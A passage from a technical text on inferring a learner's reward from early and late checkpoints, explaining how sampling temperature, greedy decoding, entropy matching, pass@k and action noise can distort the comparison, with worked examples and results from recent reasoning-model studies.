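Resampling controls what the sampler does to the logits, but not what training did to them. If $\ell_E$ and $\ell_L$ are the early and late logits, and the observer samples both checkpoints at temperature $T$ without truncation, the apparent reward is, up to a constant per state,

$$\hat{r}(a) = \frac{\ell_L(a) - \ell_E(a)}{T}$$

At $T = 1$, learner S therefore still appears to have acquired a reward of 2, 1 and 0, and the two checkpoints still differ in entropy. The apparent reward is 4, 2 and 0 at $T = 0.5$, and 1, 0.5 and 0 at $T = 2$. Changing the common temperature rescales the apparent reward but never reorders it, so in a one-step task a temperature sweep can't show that S was only sharpened. In longer tasks, temperature also affects which states each checkpoint reaches, so a sweep can show whether a difference between the checkpoints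 depends on being in particular states.

The same is true for continuous actions. If a robot draws its actions from a bell curve, a temperature of $T$ multiplies the curve's width by $\sqrt{T}$. Early and late widths of 1 and 0.5 become 2 and 1 at a temperature of 4, so the late policy is still half as wide as the early one.

The leftover difference can be described as a difference in effective temperature, even though the sampler is set to the same temperature for both. S's logits are three times as large as the early checkpoint's, so sampling S at 0.8 gives the same choice probabilities as sampling the early checkpoint at about 0.27.

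Varying the temperature of only the early checkpoint is more informative. With the late checkpoint kept at temperature 1, the early one matches S at one third but never matches P. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison between base models sampled at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5 and fine-tuned versions sampled at 1, on the grounds that temperature "can only flatten or sharpen what the base model already prefers". For the base model Qwen3-14B, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 reduced the distance to the target distribution from 0.246 to 0.209. Both fine-tuned versions were much closer to the target than the base model was at any temperature where it still produced a meaningful share of valid outputs, so changing the temperature could not account for the effect of fine-tuning.

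### Greedy choice

At a temperature of zero, a policy always takes its highest-scoring action. This greedy choice stays the same when the logits are rescaled uniformly, and the rescaling can even differ between states as long as each state's top action stays on top. The early checkpoint and S both choose A, so the observer sees no change between them, but P chooses B, which shows the observer that a preference has changed. The bell-curve robot's greedy choice is its average action, which stays the same if only the curve's width shrinks.

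In T-REX, two identical trajectories have identical feature totals, so the pair has no effect on the inferred reward. With S and a deterministic environment, every pair is identical. With P, the early checkpoint always chooses A and the late one always chooses B, and the loss keeps falling as the network widens the gap between their rewards. Greedy samples can therefore show the direction of a change but not its size. They also exaggerate small changes near a tie. If A's logit stays at 1 while B's rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the greedy choice switches from A to B although the policy has barely changed.

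Greedy trajectories also don't reflect changes below the top action. They would stay the same if training swapped B and C but left A on top, or if only B's score rose from 0.5 to 0.75, as in the earlier case.

Removing the randomness can also trap the robot in a loop. Suppose the robot most often chooses a door that leads to an empty storeroom, and from there most often returns to the corridor. A greedy robot goes back and forth until the episode ends, while a robot that samples its actions will eventually try another door. If only one checkpoint has such a loop, the observer may mistake this side effect of greedy action selection for evidence of a reward for avoiding the storeroom.

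### Greedy and sampled accuracy after training for certainty

Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) make the argument about effective temperature explicitly in *Entropy Regularization*. They fine-tuned language models on worked solutions with the usual imitation loss plus a penalty on the entropy of each token choice, which pushes the model to be more certain. They then compared these models with ones trained without the penalty. The measurement problem is the same as when comparing early and late checkpoints of one learner, although these models were trained separately.

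The table shows the percentage of problems solved without the penalty and with the best penalty strength tested. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MBPP contains short programming tasks, and MATH contains competition problems. The sampled results use a temperature of 0.8.

| Benchmark | Greedy, no penalty | Greedy, penalty | Sampled, no penalty | Sampled, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.12 | 58.16 | 38.25 | 57.25 |
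| MBPP | 52.70 | 57.10 | 42.23 | 52.35 |
| MATH | 42.00 | 47.17 | 36.96 | 46.75 |

The gains are about twice as large under sampling as under greedy decoding. Dhanakshirur and colleagues expected this, because the penalty is meant to take probability away from wrong answers, and probability outside the top path hardly affects greedy decoding. They also switched off top-k and top-p truncation, which would have excluded the improbable tokens that the penalty acts on. But they point out that sampling a sharpened model at 0.8 resembles sampling the original at a lower temperature, so the sampled gain alone cannot show whether the answers are better or the effective temperature is just lower. For this reason, and because greedy accuracy was higher, they use greedy accuracy in their main results.

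Effective temperature seems to matter a lot on GSM8K. Sampling instead of choosing greedily lowers the model's score by 10.9 points without the penalty, but by only 0.9 points with it. The penalised model puts so much probability on its top choices that sampling at a temperature of 0.8 hardly affects its score, which may explain much of the 19-point gain under sampling.

The greedy gain of 9 points can't come from rescaling, so the penalty must have changed some of the model's top choices, even though it rewards certainty and contains no information about which answers are correct. When the researchers trained on final answers without the working, the strongest penalty cut greedy accuracy from 11.2% to 5.6%. A change in the top choice is therefore evidence of more than uniform sharpening, but not proof that the training signal favoured the new choice. This makes it risky to infer a goal from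 greedy behaviour.

### Success over many attempts

Studies of reasoning models often measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent samples solves a problem. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ per attempt, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, the standard unbiased estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

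averaged over problems. With one correct answer in four samples, for example, pass@1 is 25% and pass@2 is 50%. Pass@1 is ordinary sampled accuracy, while a large $k$ also gives credit for answers that the model rarely produces.

Reinforcement-trained models often beat their base models on pass@$k$ at $k = 1$ and lose to them at large $k$. Sharpening alone can produce this pattern, even when both checkpoints rank the actions identically. Suppose A is the correct action on one task and C on another, and each checkpoint has the same logits on both tasks. Average pass@1 is 35% for the early checkpoint and 41% for the sharpened checkpoint S. Average pass@16 is 98% for the early checkpoint but only 74% for S, because S rarely samples C.

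Crossings in published data can also be artefacts of the measurement. Yang compared nine public reinforcement-trained models with their base models at a temperature of 0.6, with limits between 3,000 and 16,000 tokens. Only one showed a statistically supported crossing, and it lost that support after a correction for testing several models. For DeepScaleR on the same 1,000 prompts, the curves did not cross with a limit of 8,000 tokens, crossed without statistical support at 16,000, and crossed with statistical support at 32,000.

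Yang also challenges the idea that training turns each success rate into one predictable new rate. A base model solved two problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 14 of 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the resulting model, ProRL, solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. But this contrast doesn't rule out sharpening. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 11%, and sharpening squares the probability of every answer and rescales the results. If the other 89% is spread evenly over 89 wrong answers, the correct answer rises to 58%. If it all belongs to a single wrong answer, the correct one falls to 1.5%. This fits the finding that, on problems the trained model could no longer solve, it had usually settled on one wrong answer, often the base model's most common mistake.

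### Where the top choices differ

A more direct approach is to find the points where two checkpoints differ in their most likely next token. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* for Qwen3-4B-Base and a model trained from it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. They tested both on 120 AIME problems with the same prompt, a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a limit of 8,192 tokens.

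They then built a hybrid of the two models. At each step, the hybrid runs both models on the text so far. If their top tokens differ, it takes the reinforcement-trained model's top token, and otherwise it samples from the base model. The top tokens differed at about 4% of positions. If training had only rescaled the base model's logits, the top tokens would never have differed. Accuracy was 10.00% for the base model, 19.32% for the trained model and 18.44% for the hybrid. The hybrid therefore recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% interval 77.0% to 108.6%).

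Taking the top token is also less random than sampling one, so part of the hybrid's gain could come from lower randomness. Zhang and colleagues controlled for this. Every hybrid response began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word raised its accuracy to 13.23%. Also using the base model's own top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed raised it to 14.74%. Using the trained model's top token at those positions instead gave the hybrid's 18.44%. With the opening word fixed, reducing randomness at these positions added 1.5 points, and using the trained model's choices added another 3.7.

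The researchers also tried sharpening the base model directly, with a method that aims to raise the probability of each complete response to the fourth power. This recovered 17.7% of the training gain on MATH-500, an easier benchmark, and between 19% and 27% for two other pairs of models. On AIME it did not consistently improve results, and the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Sharpening therefore explains only a small part of the improvement in these models, at least with the settings tested.

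Different top tokens do not necessarily reflect different goals. In 38 successful hybrid responses to problems that the base model had failed, about three quarters of the replacements that changed the text were ordinary wording changes, such as paraphrases. An observer who treated every replacement as evidence about the reward would mostly infer a writing style.

The hybrid kept more of the base model's variety than the trained model did. The table gives pass@k in percent from a separate run, which drew 512 samples per problem from the base and trained models and 256 from the hybrid.

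| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 128 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.26 | 31.02 | 43.29 | 52.50 | 61.64 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.77 | 39.41 | 51.85 | 57.10 | 61.40 |
| Qwen3-4B, hybrid | 18.98 | 41.69 | 54.73 | 60.96 | 67.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.77 | 38.64 | 50.18 | 58.09 | 68.33 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.32 | 50.10 | 57.35 | 60.64 | 66.82 |
| Qwen3-8B, hybrid | 27.16 | 51.69 | 58.31 | 64.20 | 72.50 |

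For the 4B models, the hybrid leads the trained model by 6.10 points at $k = 256$, with a 95% interval from 0.82 to 11.02. Its lead over the base model is less certain, because the interval for that difference includes zero. The hybrid runs both models at every step, so it uses more computation per attempt than either model alone.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a poor choice of temperature was limiting the trained 4B model's performance. Its pass@256 was 58.25% at a temperature of 0.4, 61.40% at 0.6 and 59.10% at 0.8, so none brought it close to the hybrid. The test is narrower than a full sweep because the base model stayed at 0.6. If training had multiplied the logits by a constant, raising the trained model's temperature by the same factor would restore the base model's behaviour. But going from 0.6 to 0.8 can undo a factor of at most 1.33. For comparison, learner S's logits grew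 by a factor of 3. Small differences between settings also may not be meaningful, because the base model's accuracy varied between about 8.2% and 10.26% across repeated runs.

### Pooling samples across temperatures

The best temperature can vary by problem as well as by model. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, sampled four Qwen3 models at temperatures from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1, with one response per question at 0 and 1,024 at every other temperature. They counted a question as solved if any sample at any temperature solved it. Averaged over five benchmarks, the share of questions solved was 7.3 percentage points higher than with 1,024 samples at 0.6 alone. For Qwen3-4B on the 2025 AIME problems, the share rose from 60.0% to 73.3%.

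Pooling uses about twelve times as many samples, but that doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. After excluding correct answers reached by invalid reasoning, Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B solved no more of these problems with 13,312 samples per question at a single temperature than with 1,024. Their individual examples are weaker evidence. One question had 2 correct answers in 1,024 attempts at 0.7 and none at 0.9, but if the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, there would still be a 14% chance of no successes at 0.9.

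They also compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, a version of it trained further by reinforcement learning. Polaris ran at its recommended temperature of 1.4, and the base model at temperatures from 0 to 1.4, with 128 samples per question. The base model did not match Polaris at any single temperature, but it did when its samples were pooled across temperatures. Each model then failed on three of the 2025 AIME questions, two of which were the same for both.

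Comparing the models at one temperature would therefore have made training seem responsible for solving questions that the base model could already solve at another. Such a comparison can also make training look harmful if the chosen temperature suits the base model better. However, Polaris ran at only one temperature, and pooling across temperatures might have helped it too. The models matched only in which questions they could ever solve, and Polaris solved clearly more when each had few attempts.

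An observer inferring a reward should also keep samples drawn at different temperatures separate, because pooling them distorts the estimated scores, just as pooling a learner's actions does when the learner's $\beta$ changes.

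## Adjusting temperature until entropy is equal

At a shared temperature, learner S still chooses less randomly than the early checkpoint, because training tripled its logits. An observer can correct for this by setting the two checkpoints' temperatures separately so that their entropies are equal. At a temperature of 3, S has the same choice probabilities as the early checkpoint at 1, and its apparent reward disappears. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) matched a reasoning model to its base model in this way to compare how many problems each could solve. The procedure and worked examples below go beyond the published work by extending the method to reward inference.

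### Which entropy to match

An observer can measure entropy at three levels. Token entropy, or action entropy for a robot, is the spread of a single choice, averaged over many steps. Sequence entropy is the spread of whole responses or trajectories, and equals the expected sum of the entropies at each step. Answer entropy is the spread of final answers only, so two solutions that reach the same number count as the same outcome.

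These measures can move in opposite directions during training. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared five reinforcement-trained models with the models they started from. They drew 32 responses to each question in five mathematics benchmarks, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. They computed token entropy by running each response back through the model that wrote it and using the probabilities of the full vocabulary at every position. They computed answer entropy from how often each final answer occurred among the 32 responses, counting all unfinished responses as the same answer.

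The table gives averages over the benchmarks, before and after reinforcement learning, with entropies in nats.

| Trained model | Accuracy (%) | Token entropy | Answer entropy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 54.5 → 65.4 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 10,422 → 6,479 |
| AceReason-7B | 69.2 → 75.2 | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 7,745 → 6,995 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2 → 74.7 | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 7,745 → 10,096 |
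| AceReason-14B | 75.4 → 79.6 | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 | 6,755 → 8,697 |
| DAPO-32B | 43.0 → 61.3 | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 1,426 → 4,989 |

Answer entropy fell in every model, but token entropy rose in ProRL and DAPO-32B. An observer would therefore have to lower ProRL's temperature to match its base model's token entropy, but would probably have to raise it to match the base model's answer entropy. Sequence entropy, roughly estimated as token entropy times response length, falls from about 4,600 to 3,400 nats for ProRL but rises from about 260 to 1,450 for DAPO-32B.

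The two 7B models in the table started from the same base model. Wu, Xuan and colleagues found that Skywork-OR1-7B had lower token entropy but higher answer entropy than the other model on all five benchmarks.

Token or action entropy is the natural quantity to match for reward inference, because temperature acts on single choices and the apparent reward of a trajectory is a sum of log-ratios for single choices. Answer entropy is less suitable because a learner rewarded for correct answers should concentrate on them, and matching answer entropy would partly undo this.

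The estimate also depends on the following details:

- **The distribution.** The observer should compute entropy from the probabilities that the sampler uses, after dividing the logits by the temperature. The description of the method in *The Invisible Leash?* doesn't mention this division, so the token entropies in the table may belong to the models at a temperature of 1, even though the responses came from sampling at 0.6.
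- **The calculation.** With access to the logits, the observer can calculate each entropy exactly. If a system reveals only the probability $p$ of the token it chose, the average of $-\ln p$ over many samples estimates the same quantity with more noise. Entropies calculated from counts tend to be too low, and with 32 responses they can't exceed $\ln 32$, or 3.47 nats.
- **The states.** Wu, Xuan and colleagues measured each model on its own responses. A model that writes out more routine algebra passes through more near-certain tokens, which lowers its average even if it is no more certain in any given situation. Measuring both checkpoints on the same states avoids this.

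### Finding the temperature

1. Collect a fixed set of reference states, half from the early checkpoint's trajectories and half from the late one's. For a language model, a state is a prompt plus the response so far.
2. Switch off top-k and top-p truncation, which makes entropy jump as actions enter or leave the permitted set.
3. Run both checkpoints on every reference state and store the logits.
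4. Choose a target, such as the early checkpoint's average entropy at a temperature of 1.
5. Find one temperature at which the late checkpoint's average entropy is below the target and another at which it is above.
6. Try the midpoint. If the entropy is too low, it becomes the new lower limit, and otherwise the new upper limit. Repeat until the entropy is close enough to the target.
7. Draw new trajectories from both checkpoints at their matched temperatures and infer the reward from those.

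Steps 5 and 6 use bisection, which requires no new samples because the observer can recalculate the entropies from the stored logits. For learner S, the target entropy is 1.020 nats. The temperature limits start at 1 and 4, so the first midpoint is 2.5, where the entropy is 0.989, which is too low. The next midpoint is 3.25, where the entropy is 1.031, which is too high. After ten steps, the limits are 0.003 apart, on either side of 3.

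Bisection works because entropy in a fixed state always rises with temperature. Let $\ell$ be the logits and $Z$ the sum of $\exp(\ell/T)$ over all actions. Entropy is then

$$H = \ln Z - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell]}{T}$$

where the average $\mathbb{E}$ is over the policy's own choices at temperature $T$. Differentiating $\ln Z$ gives $-\mathbb{E}[\ell]/T^2$. Differentiating the other term gives $+\mathbb{E}[\ell]/T^2$, which cancels it, plus a contribution from the change in the average itself. Only that contribution remains:

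$$\frac{dH}{dT} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}{T^3}$$

A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all the logits are equal. If entropy rises with temperature in each reference state, the average over those states rises too, so at most one temperature matches the target entropy. If training only multiplied the logits by a constant, the matching temperature equals that constant, and using it makes the two policies identical.

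The formula also shows how precise the match is. For S, entropy rises by 0.60 nats per unit of temperature at $T = 1$ but by only 0.05 at $T = 3$. Near $T = 3$, an error of 0.01 nats in the target entropy therefore moves the matched temperature by about 0.2.

#### When the search fails

Entropy may not rise steadily with temperature if the observer measures it on newly sampled trajectories instead of fixed states. Suppose a robot first chooses between a hall and a storeroom, with logits of 2 and 0. The hall has eight equally attractive doors, so its entropy is $\ln 8$, or 2.08 nats, at any temperature. The storeroom has one door, so its entropy is zero. Raising the temperature makes the first choice more random but sends the robot into the storeroom more often. The average entropy over the two steps is 1.07 nats at a temperature of 0.5, 1.10 at 1, 1.05 at 2 and 0.98 at 4. Some target entropies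 therefore have two matching temperatures, and others have none. Sequence entropy is twice this average, so it has the same problem.

Matching entropy may also be impossible in a fixed state. Wu, Xuan and colleagues give an example in which a policy chooses the wrong one of two responses 90% of the time. Training it on a reward for the correct response changes the probabilities to 50% each and raises entropy from 0.325 to 0.693 nats. The late logits are now equal, so no temperature can lower the late entropy to 0.325. The early checkpoint could reach 0.693 only at an infinite temperature. If the policy instead starts at 50% each, the same training produces 90% correct responses and lowers entropy to 0.325, so learning from a reward can raise or lower entropy.

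For a robot that draws its actions from a bell curve of width $\sigma$, the matching temperature can be calculated directly, without a search. The entropy of one action is $\frac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e \sigma^2)$ and temperature multiplies the width by $\sqrt{T}$, so the late checkpoint matches the early one at $T = (\sigma_E/\sigma_L)^2$. If the early width is 1 and the late width is 0.5, the temperature is 4. If the robot has several joints whose widths changed by different factors, each joint needs its own temperature.

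### The example learners at equal entropy

The observer can make the two checkpoints' entropies equal by raising the late checkpoint's temperature or lowering the early checkpoint's. The table shows the apparent rewards of A, B and C under both options. The last column shows the earlier case in which B's score rose from 0.5 to 0.75 while the temperature fell to one third.

| Comparison | Learner S | Learner P | B's score raised |
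|---|---|---|---|
| Both at temperature 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 1.75, 0 |
| Late checkpoint heated | 0, 0, 0 | −0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.05, 0.28, 0 |
| Early checkpoint cooled | 0, 0, 0 | −1.5, 1.5, 0 | 0.62, 1.06, 0 |

For S, adjusting either checkpoint correctly gives no reward. For P, heating the late checkpoint to a temperature of 3 gives A and B rewards equal to the exact changes in their scores, while cooling the early checkpoint to one third gives rewards three times as large. The observer's choice of which checkpoint to adjust affects the size of P's result but not its sign.

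In the last column, matching also leads the observer to name B instead of A. The result isn't exact, because raising B's score changes entropy even at a fixed temperature. At the early temperature, this effect is only 0.006 nats, so the matched temperature is 2.87 instead of 3, and a little of the old preference for A remains. At the late temperature, the same change in score raises entropy by 0.13 nats, so cooling leaves a larger error.

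P's factor of three is specific to this example, where P has the same logits as S with A and B swapped. In general, the two options can give rewards with different relative sizes, and with more than three actions, two actions with similar rewards can even switch order. An observer should try both options and rely only on the conclusions they share.

Each option also has practical drawbacks. Cooling makes rare actions rarer, so the observer needs more samples to see them. Heating a language model spreads probability over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, most of them nonsensical in context. Yue and colleagues found that their base model's performance dropped at temperatures above 1 because its text became less coherent. A language model sharpened as much as S might therefore produce little usable text at the temperature that equalizes entropy.

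### Matching state by state

Equal average entropy can hide that a learner became more certain in one place and less certain in another. Suppose the early robot has logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three actions in both the corridor and the storeroom, with an entropy of 0.83 nats in each. The late robot has logits of 3, 1.5 and 0 in the corridor and 1, 0.5 and 0 in the storeroom. Its entropies are 0.62 and 1.02 nats, which average 0.82. Because the two robots' averages are nearly equal, the observer would hardly adjust the temperature.

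The apparent reward would then be 1, 0.5 and 0 in the corridor and −1, −0.5 and 0 in the storeroom. Action A is still the robot's favourite in both rooms, but these values make it look as if the robot had come to like A in the corridor and dislike it in the storeroom. Matching entropy separately in each room, with the late robot's temperature set to 1.5 in the corridor and 0.5 in the storeroom, removes both false rewards.

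An observer with access to both checkpoints' logits can match their entropies during sampling. At each step, the observer runs both checkpoints on the current state, computes the early checkpoint's entropy, and finds the temperature that gives the late checkpoint the same entropy. In a long text, this means finding a new temperature for every token.

Matching entropy state by state also removes more information. With only two actions, equal entropy means that the probabilities are either the same or swapped, so the comparison can show only whether the more likely action changed, which a greedy comparison would also show. If a learner became more certain in one room because its reward there grew, the matching removes that change too. A sensible compromise is to match entropy over groups of similar states, such as all the steps in one room or all the tokens in one type of problem, and check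 whether the inferred reward depends on the grouping.

### An entropy-matched comparison of reasoning models

Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning gives language models new reasoning abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably. They compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, usually at a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a limit of 16,384 tokens. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

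They also followed this change through training. On the training problems, the base model Qwen2.5-7B had a pass@1 of 9.9% and a pass@256 of 67.2%. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, pass@1 was 26.1% and pass@256 was 66.3%. After 450 steps, they were 42.5% and 64.3%.

Output entropy usually falls during such training, so the trained models might have solved fewer problems simply because their responses varied less. To test this, Yue and colleagues kept Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 0.6 and raised the temperature of its trained version until their output entropies were approximately equal. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the trained model's entropy rose from 0.22 at a temperature of 0.6 to 0.47 at 0.9, which matched the base model's. Raising the temperature slightly improved the trained model's pass@k, but it remained below the base model's. The researchers concluded that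 lower entropy contributes to the loss of coverage but doesn't fully explain it.

Their description of the test doesn't define output entropy, but 0.47 is probably an average per token, because it is close to the token entropies in *The Invisible Leash?* and far too low for whole responses of this kind. If training had only multiplied the logits by 1.5, raising the model's temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 would have restored the base model's behaviour and its pass@k. The remaining gap is therefore evidence against uniform sharpening. It doesn't rule out uneven sharpening, as in the corridor and storeroom, because the match was only approximate and used one temperature for every token.

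Other results from the same paper are compatible with a large amount of sharpening. On the 2024 AIME problems, the base model solved 23 of 30 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. For two of the problems, the researchers measured how probable the trained model's responses were under the base model. These responses resembled the ones the base model was most likely to produce, as a sharpened copy's responses would.

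#### Later replies

One objection is that a base model given hundreds of attempts may guess correct answers. Wu, Xuan and colleagues describe a reply by Wen and colleagues (2025), who require both the reasoning and the answer to be correct and find a stronger benefit from reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand. They found at least one response with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K questions that the base model answered, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of those successes, but the check covered few problems, and GSM8K is an easy benchmark.

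The base model also doesn't always catch up. Qwen3-4B caught up only when Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe pooled its samples across temperatures, and Yang found a crossing in tests of DeepScaleR only at the longer token limits.

*The Invisible Leash?* largely supports the finding that coverage shrinks. With up to 8,192 attempts per question, the second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its base model didn't, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. A puzzle about colouring graphs with 20 vertices was one of the clear exceptions. On the first attempt, the first version of ProRL was right 88% of the time and the base model 0%. After 4,096 attempts, ProRL had solved all the puzzles and the base model 90%.

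ProRL also provides evidence that lower token entropy can't be the whole explanation. Both versions lost more mathematics questions than they gained, even though ProRL's average token entropy on mathematics was higher than its base model's. Matching token entropy here would mean lowering ProRL's temperature, which would probably reduce its coverage further.

The effect of raising a trained model's sampling temperature may depend on what the model was trained for. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) studied models trained only to become more certain, without a reward for correct answers. Their average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks fell steadily as the temperature rose, in tests repeated with 16 random seeds. The accuracy of reinforcement-trained models often rose. A temperature sweep could therefore supplement entropy matching by helping an observer recognise a learner trained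 only for certainty. But the contrast isn't reliable enough to serve as a test by itself. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, for example, raising a reinforcement-trained model's temperature from 0.6 to 0.8 slightly reduced its pass@256.

### Learners trained to a target entropy

If the person training the learner also plans to infer its reward, they can try to keep entropy steady from the start. Soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for training simulated robots, has a version that does this automatically. Its training objective includes an entropy bonus, and the algorithm increases the bonus's weight when entropy is below a target and reduces it when entropy is above it.

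He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, use a similar method for language models. At training step $k$, they estimate the model's entropy $e_k$ from its latest responses and give the entropy bonus a weight of

$$\alpha_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } e_k \le 0.2 \\ 0 & \text{if } e_k > 0.2 \end{cases}$$

The number $c_k$ starts at 0. After each step, it rises by 0.005 if entropy is below 0.2 and falls by 0.005 if entropy is above 0.2. A fixed weight was hard to choose, and its effect depended heavily on the training data, so He and colleagues introduced this rule.

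The rule keeps entropy from falling much below 0.2 but doesn't reduce higher entropy, so an early checkpoint can still be more random than a late one. Arbitrary Entropy Policy Optimization (AEPO), a 2025 method, is designed to hold entropy at a chosen level by training on additional samples drawn at a higher or lower temperature as needed.

Developers use these targets to improve training, not to make checkpoints comparable. He et al. found that models whose entropy collapsed early generally performed worse on tests. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) recommends choosing a training temperature that keeps the "temperature-adjusted entropy" near 0.3. In its experiments, training at a temperature of 0.6 started with an entropy of only about 0.15. All four reported test scores were better after training at 0.85 than at 0.6 or 1.0.

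Even if entropy stayed constant during training, the observer would still need to resample and match it. The training algorithm measures entropy at the training temperature on the learner's current responses to training problems. Checkpoints with equal entropy by that measure may have different entropy on the observer's reference states. The entropy bonus also becomes part of what the learner optimises, so if a late checkpoint still occasionally chooses an action, the reason may be the bonus rather than any reward for the action.

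### When only recordings exist

An observer who can't run the checkpoints can't resample them at a new temperature, but the recorded choices may still show whether a change in randomness is enough to explain the difference between early and late behaviour. Swait and Louviere introduced a test for this in 1993, and researchers use it to study consumer and patient preferences.

Their data come from discrete choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between options with different features. The usual model gives option $i$ a value $V_i$ and a probability of

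$$P_i = \frac{\exp(\theta V_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\theta V_j)}$$

as in *Comparing internet and face-to-face surveys as methods for eliciting preferences*. The scale $\theta$ is higher when choices are less random, so it plays the role of $1/T$. A single data set can't separate $\theta$ from the size of the values, and researchers usually set it to 1. With two data sets, they can set one scale to 1 and estimate the other relative to it, as *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives’ names influence stated choice outputs?* explains.

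The test compares two models of the data. The restricted model has the same values for both data sets but allows their scales to differ. The unrestricted model fits each data set separately. If $LL_R$ and $LL_U$ are the log-likelihoods of the best restricted and unrestricted fits, the test statistic is

$$LR = -2\,(LL_R - LL_U)$$

If preferences are equal, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the unrestricted model has extra parameters. A large value means a change in scale can't account for the difference.

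*Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* applied the test to a problem very similar to comparing early and late checkpoints. It checked whether people's preferences stayed the same from the first part of a survey to the last. Respondents might choose more consistently as they learn the task, or more randomly as they tire, so the restricted model let the scale differ between the parts.

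For the robot, suppose the observer has 100 early and 100 late choices between A, B and C, in exactly the proportions that the policies predict. The unrestricted model has four parameters, two values for each checkpoint with C fixed at 0. The restricted model has three parameters, two shared values and a relative scale. The models differ by one parameter, so the test has one degree of freedom and its 5% threshold is 3.84. For learner S, the restricted model fits perfectly with a relative scale of 3, and the statistic is 0. For learner P, the statistic is about 13, so the observer rejects the hypothesis of equal preferences.

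The relative scale means little once the test has rejected equal preferences. For P, the best restricted fit gives a scale of about 7, although the temperature fell by a factor of only 3. *Incorporating end-users’ voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention*, a study in South Africa and Zimbabwe, had the same problem. Preferences differed between the countries, with a test statistic of 44.47, so the researchers could not test for a difference in scale and analysed the countries separately. An observer of a learner can likewise fit a policy to each set of recordings and then match the entropies of the two fitted policies.

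The test needs more than two actions or more than one situation. With a single choice between two actions, the restricted model has as many parameters as the unrestricted one, and a change in scale can explain any change that doesn't reverse the order. With many situations, the simple version assumes the scale changed by the same factor in all of them. The robot that became sharper in the corridor and less sharp in the storeroom would fail the test, even though its preference order stayed the same. The observer can allow a different scale for each room, but this needs more data and makes real changes in preference harder to detect.

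Each recording also needs to come from a short period of training. If the learner's temperature fell while the observer was collecting the late data, those data mix choices from several policies. No single scale fits such a mixture exactly, as with the Boltzmann learner's pooled actions, so with enough data the test will falsely detect a change in preferences.

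## Holding action noise fixed

During training, a controller often adds action noise to make the learner explore, and may reduce that noise over time. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends reducing it because this improved performance in most of its experiments. Recordings of such a learner become less noisy by design. An observer can remove this difference by rerunning the early and late checkpoints under the same outside noise. The procedure below combines practices from game benchmarks, robot learning and simulation studies, but does not appear to have been published as a protocol for reward inference.

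### Kinds of action noise

The simplest kind of noise sometimes replaces the policy's action with a random one. Suppose this happens with probability $\varepsilon$ and there are $|A|$ actions. A policy that would otherwise always take its favourite action then takes it with probability $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/|A|$, and each other action with probability $\varepsilon/|A|$. With three doors and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the delivery robot picks its favourite door 93% of the time. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), which proposes standards for testing agents on Atari games, warns that this noise can do a lot of damage where one wrong move is fatal. In Q\*bert, it can send the player off the edge of the pyramid.

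Controllers with continuous actions usually use Gaussian noise, adding a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ to each joint's command. If the draws are independent from step to step, their effects partly cancel out. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, a common alternative, drifts slowly and can push a robot in one direction for many steps. Two checkpoints with the same $\sigma$ but different kinds of noise are therefore not equally disturbed.

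Sticky actions repeat the learner's previous action with probability $\varsigma$ instead of carrying out the new one. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* proposes a $\varsigma$ of 0.25, which delays a new action by two or more steps only about 6% of the time. A learner that keeps choosing the same action is unaffected, while one that switches actions at every step is affected often. Two checkpoints run with the same $\varsigma$ can therefore have different numbers of altered actions.

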